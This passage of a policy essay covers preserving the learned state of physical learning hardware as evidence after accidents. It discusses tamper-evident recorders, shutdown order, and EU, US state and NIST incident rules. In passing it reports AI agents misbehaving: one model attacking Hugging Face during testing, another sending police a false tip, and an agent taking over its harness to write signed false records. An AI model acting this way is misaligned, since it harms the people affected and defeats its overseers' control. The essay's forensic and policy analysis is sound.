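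The most recent readouts need the best protection. Ten of them take up 7.5 gigabytes, so a small armoured memory built to crash standards could hold those and the latest inputs, with the other 1,490 on an ordinary drive. The machine could also transmit its readouts. Sending one a minute averages 100 megabits a second, which is manageable in a factory but probably too much for a vehicle in the mountains.

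When the power fails, the recorder might have time for one more readout. Storing it would take 7.5 joules, which a capacitor of about a tenth of a farad charged to 12 volts could supply. The recorder would also need enough converters to read the learner in about a second, and a violent crash could destroy the hardware before the readout finishes. A last readout would be useful, but the one from the previous minute has to be good enough by itself.

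The ethical black box draft protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum. This catches accidental damage, but someone who alters a record can simply calculate a new checksum to match. A stronger design would use a cryptographic hash H, a short fingerprint of the data for which nobody can practically construct a match, and link each record to the one before:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1)).

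Altering one record changes every later fingerprint. If the recorder sends the newest fingerprint to an outside body every minute, the manufacturer can't alter earlier records without being caught, and the outside body never sees the data. A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long, so this takes almost no bandwidth or storage.

Several groups are working on similar protection for AI agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed records of an agent's messages, actions and written reasoning. Tidwell proposes sending logs to isolated storage where nobody can change them. Both methods can show that a record hasn't changed since it was stored, but not that it was true when stored. A faulty sensor, or an agent that had taken over its harness, could produce a validly signed false record.

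### Freezing, isolating or switching off

Someone at the scene of an incident has to decide what to do with a learner that is still running. Rescuing people and preventing further harm come first. After that, the best way to preserve the evidence depends on the hardware.

| Learner | Power on, learning off | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor circuit | Voltages leak away slowly | State may be gone within seconds |
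| Memristor chip | State mostly stable | State mostly stable, but temporary digital settings are lost |
| Phase-change chip | Conductances keep drifting | Conductances keep drifting, and temporary digital settings are lost |
| Neuron culture | Nobody can switch learning off | Cells die if their life support stops |

Switching off is therefore the wrong first response for some of these machines. It can also endanger people. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the loss of power locked the frame around the injured man's arm, and the investigators recommended a design that couldn't seize up under load.

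Isolation means cutting the machine off from its motors and networks while leaving the power on. This stops further harm, but if the machine is still learning, it will start to adapt to the sudden loss of sensor input. Learning should therefore stop before isolation or at the same moment. For most electronic learners, a reasonable order is to make the machine safe, stop its learning, isolate it, take a full readout, check the copy, and only then cut the power. If an agent is attacking someone's computers, there may be no time for that order, and cutting its connections must come first.

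NASA's F-15 had an automatic version of the early steps. A monitor called the floating limiter detected network commands that kept pushing in one direction. When a command reached the moving limit, the monitor stopped the network from learning. If the problem persisted for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the monitor disconnected the network and the aircraft returned to its conventional controls. In a simulated network failure, the limiter kept peak acceleration to about 2.3 g, compared with 10.5 g under an earlier monitor.

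The F-15 could do this because it had a conventional controller to fall back on. A physical learner that is the only thing keeping a drone in the air can't be disconnected, but it could stop learning while the drone lands. Designers would need to build in a switch that stops the learning from the start, as the Pennsylvania group did for its circuit. The switch should also work automatically, since people may not be able to reach it after a crash.

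### Cost and privacy

Manufacturers can object that a recorder would add thousands of converters, a large drive and a steady power drain to hardware that is attractive because it is simple and uses little power. That objection is probably decisive for a small sensor. It is weaker for a vehicle or a surgical robot, where the recorder would be a small part of the price and a failure could kill someone.

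The recorder also needs much less storage if only part of the machine learns, as on the Tsinghua chip. If 1 percent of a billion weights learned, each readout would take 7.5 megabytes, and 25 hours of readouts would take about 11 gigabytes. Ordinary logging of inputs and actions already works on a large scale. According to NVIDIA, Uber's system for reconstructing what its AI agents did handles more than 200,000 sessions a day.

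Privacy is the harder objection, because the ethical black box can store camera images and sound, and a care robot would be recording them in somebody's bedroom. Overwriting the data after a day limits the exposure, and encryption can keep the owner and manufacturer from browsing it. Tidwell would allow access only for formal investigations and regulatory audits. Dividing the encryption key could also prevent anyone from opening the recording alone.

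A replay needs exactly what the learner received, which conflicts with the usual privacy advice to record less. A recorder could store the processed signals that reach the learner and leave out the original video. Those signals would be enough for a replay and harder for a person to interpret, though someone might still recover a face from them. Without the video, an investigator also could not check whether the processing had gone wrong.

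SAFE's list has a similar problem, because it asks members to preserve credentials. A collection of working credentials would attract the kind of intruder the scheme is meant to study. Companies can reduce that risk by cancelling the credentials as soon as they have secured the evidence.

The weights may contain personal data too. If the owner of a household robot has it forget a visitor's face, older readouts will still contain what it learned about that person. With 25 hours of storage, those readouts are gone after about a day. With the 30-day history, a deleted face could remain recoverable for a month, and a readout locked after an accident would keep it until the investigation ended.

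## What the law requires to be kept

The law partly determines whether anyone fits such a recorder and how long they keep its records. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and incident reports for high-risk uses of AI. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, and US federal agencies have published voluntary advice on preserving evidence. Of these measures, only the federal advice includes preserving a model's weights after an incident, and it assumes that companies can do so.

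### Event logs in the EU

The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers machines that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It doesn't require the machine to be digital, so a memristor chip or a neuron culture that steers something would probably count. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it lists in two annexes. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

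Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help people identify risky situations and "substantial modification" of the system, monitor the product after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act doesn't specify what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, which suggests numbering each dataset and giving every training run an identifier. Those suggestions suit a company that trains a model, releases it and later trains another, but a machine that never stops learning has a single training run that lasts its whole service life.

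A manufacturer could therefore log a physical learner's sensor readings, commands and faults and plausibly comply without saving its learned state. The reference to substantial modification might require more. No single learning update is likely to be substantial, but many small ones can add up to a substantial change, and a log of inputs and outputs may not show when that happened. Regularly running the same test inputs and recording the answers would show it.

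The company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, must keep the logs for at least six months, to the extent they are under its control (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For the billion-weight machine in the previous section, six months of test answers would take about 5 gigabytes and hourly readouts 3.3 terabytes. Readouts every minute would take nearly 200 terabytes, and a full log of learning updates nearly 200 petabytes.

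A readout probably doesn't count as a log, because Article 12 is about events and a readout describes a state. In that case, nobody has to keep readouts at all. If readouts do count as logs, a recorder that overwrites them after 25 hours would break the six-month rule, unless data protection law required the earlier deletion. Neither article requires storage that can survive a crash, so a manufacturer could lawfully keep the only log inside the machine.

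### Which duties already apply

The EU postponed many of these rules in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay covers the Act's sections on classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements for those systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
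|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Provider keeps logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 73 | Provider reports and investigates serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, so the delay doesn't cover it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the national authorities that would receive the reports also gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until then.

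A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and regulators are to judge this by type and model. A system that learns in use may behave quite differently after two years but still have the design it was sold with. On that reading, learning alone would never bring an older model under the logging rules, however much each unit had changed.

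### Reporting an incident without altering the machine

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

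These limits give a company little time, but some kinds of evidence can change or disappear sooner. A capacitor circuit without power may lose its state before anyone reports the accident. A phase-change cell with a drift exponent of 0.05, last written an hour before the accident, would lose 18 percent of its conductance in two days and 25 percent in 15. A machine left running at 100 learning updates a second would make about 130 million in 15 days.

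After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Paragraph 6 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it runs any test that would change the system and could distort later findings about the cause. The provider doesn't need their permission, and the article sets no waiting period.

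A provider with a weight snapshot can easily meet this requirement by working on a copy. With a physical learner, almost any action affects the evidence, and so does leaving the system alone.

| Action after the accident | Effect on the learned state | Must the provider tell the authorities first? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine running with learning on | Changes it continually | Probably not, as this isn't an investigation |
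| Switch it off for safety | May erase it | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Read out every cell | Disturbs it slightly in some hardware | Yes, if the disturbance could affect later findings |
| Try test inputs on a machine that can't stop learning | Changes it | Yes |

Taken literally, Article 73(6) requires notice before a careful readout but not before cutting the power or letting the system keep learning, the two actions that could destroy the most evidence. It also binds only the provider, so it doesn't stop the owner's staff, who will usually reach the machine first, from doing either.

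The rule can also be read more broadly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the draft guidance as prohibiting a provider from altering the system during the investigation without informing the authorities, if the changes could affect later analysis. That wording covers changes that aren't part of an investigation, so a provider that knowingly let the machine keep learning would have to tell the authorities. This reading fits the rule's evident purpose better, but if the machine can't stop learning without losing its state, the provider would still lose evidence whether it left the machine running or shut it down.

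The provider could inform the authorities in advance by filing a plan when it starts selling the machine. The plan would describe how the machine will automatically stop learning, take a readout, then cut the power after an impact. Article 73 doesn't provide for such a plan, and it isn't clear that a general notice would satisfy a rule about a particular action.

For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and other EU laws govern reports of injuries. Since the duty to investigate follows a report under Article 73, the ban on altering the system may not apply when, say, a learning implant injures its wearer. Any protection for the evidence would then have to come from the medical device rules.

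### What the three US states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that took a great deal of computing power to train must also publish their safety standards.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires reports within 15 days, according to Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. The law sets reporting windows of 72 and 24 hours (Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the duty to hire independent auditors takes effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

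*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws require a report but don't say what investigation must follow it or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could file its report on time, delete the checkpoints the next day, and still have met its reporting duty, though other laws might forbid the deletion. This gap has done little visible harm so far with frontier models, because developers have their own reasons to keep weights that were expensive to train. OpenAI kept the model that attacked Hugging Face even though no such rule required it to. Keeping the weights of a physical learner takes equipment and planning, and a company has much less reason to do it unless the law requires it.

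The state laws would not cover most physical learners. A factory robot with a memristor controller isn't a frontier model, and its maker is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Computing power is also hard to measure in a circuit that computes by letting voltages settle, because there is no agreed way to count its operations.

Even for frontier models, it is uncertain which incidents count. A separate EU duty requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a similar uncertainty there. In another commentary, LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach counts under existing reporting laws. California officials have said that the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident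 Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

GovAI recommends seven changes, including specifying what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and better ways of tracing which agent did what. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. GovAI also proposes trying safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

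The safe harbor may affect how much evidence exists, because a company that expects its records to be used against it has a reason to record less. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In aviation, Annex 13 deals with the same problem by restricting the release of cockpit recordings. But airlines are already required to carry the recorders, whereas protection without a duty to record would leave an AI company free to keep nothing.

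### The federal practices of October 2026

NIST, the US standards institute, published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They cover incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. It can include misuse of physical machinery, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

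The list of evidence is the most specific in any of these rules. Operators should preserve weights, intermediate checkpoints, the environment the agent worked in, network logs, and the actions that safeguards rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. METR's inquiry at OpenAI would not have met that last condition, because one of the models involved in the attack did most of the reading.

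Several practices would be hard to follow with a physical learner. The operator should shut down the affected agents automatically and also preserve their weights. Software weights stay on disk after a shutdown, but shutting down a capacitor circuit may erase its weights. The operator should then rebuild the system from verified weights and check whether the new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. A neuron culture has no verified earlier version to go back to. The operator should also look for the same fault in similar agents, and this works well for physical learners too, where it means examining sister units.

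The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the advice is aimed mainly at organisations testing powerful agents before release, so it wouldn't directly address a robot already in someone's warehouse. NIST plans to revise its general advice on incident response and may extend its advice on logs to cover forensic evidence from AI (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). That revision would be a natural place to define what counts as preserving weights that aren't in a file.

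The TechRadar column *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for neglecting the organisations that agents break into. It recommends that those organisations keep their own logs for long enough and out of the agent's reach. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Six months of logs would cover both delays. A physical learner making 100 updates a second would have made more than 600 million in 72 days, so a readout taken on the day of discovery could reveal little about the machine's state when it misbehaved.

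### Objections to wider duties

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus promised simplification, but Raposo calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly give Brussels more time. A maker of experimental learning hardware might well agree, because it would have to meet logging rules that don't specify what to log, for a machine whose state may be harder to read than to use.

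The commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits, federal assessments and embedded evaluators require legal departments, which large laboratories have but smaller developers lack. It also argues that the proposals prompted by the Hugging Face attack miss its cause, because none of them addresses how OpenAI isolated its test environment or why it had switched safeguards off. That is a fair criticism of rules about paperwork, but a weaker objection to a duty to preserve evidence, since investigators used preserved logs and transcripts to trace those engineering failures.

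The rules also differ between states. beSpacific's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* warns of overlapping and conflicting state requirements that reach beyond each state's borders, and favours federal law that would override them. Most of its examples concern audits for bias. The three frontier laws are more alike, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's closely mirrors California's. Three different lists of evidence would still complicate hardware design, because a company can export a log in several formats but can't easily add a second set of readout circuits to a finished chip.

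A federal bill called FRONTIER would displace all three laws and create a confidential channel for reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill invites employees to use the channel without protecting them from being fired for it. That omission could hinder an investigation of a physical learner, because if nobody saved its state, the best remaining evidence might be the account of an engineer who had watched it behave oddly.

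### Evidence that disappears by itself

Most rules on preserving evidence require people to stop deleting things. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their retention schedules and litigation holds before an incident. A litigation hold is an instruction to suspend routine deletion when a lawsuit is likely. An employee can obey it by switching off the program that clears old files. A physical learner has no such program, because the machine overwrites its earlier state by operating.

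That kind of loss doesn't clearly violate Article 73(6), since the article restricts what a provider does in an investigation and doesn't cover what the machine does in normal use. But a company would be rash to rely on this. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, says regulators are unlikely to conclude that an organisation was merely unlucky, and that they ask whether it took appropriate measures for the risk. Wityak was talking about employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, where companies often discover after an incident that they never stored the logs they thought they had, but regulators could reasonably ask the same question about a learning machine.

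The answer should depend on how the state was lost. If fire destroyed a machine that had been transmitting readouts every hour, the company did about all anyone could expect. If a technician left the surviving machine running for a week when it had a switch to stop learning, the loss was easily avoidable. The hardest case is a machine that never had the switch. Nobody did anything wrong on the day, and the evidence was lost because a designer left the switch out years earlier to save space on a chip. Wityak advises companies that decide against a safeguard to record why, what they do instead and when they will reconsider. A designer who leaves out readout circuits could do the same.

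Surviving evidence also needs a chain of custody, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the custody of changeable AI evidence as an unsolved problem. For ordinary weights, they recommend a cryptographic hash and a signature. A hash can protect a readout from a chip in the same way, but it can't show that the chip itself is unchanged, because measurement noise makes two readings of the same chip differ slightly, and their hashes then differ too.

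The custody record for a physical learner would therefore have to show both who held the object and how they treated it. It would include each time someone applied power, whether learning was off, how many times they read each cell, and how warm the chip got in storage. Reading the cells may disturb them, so the opposing sides' experts would do best to attend the first readout together and agree to share the result.
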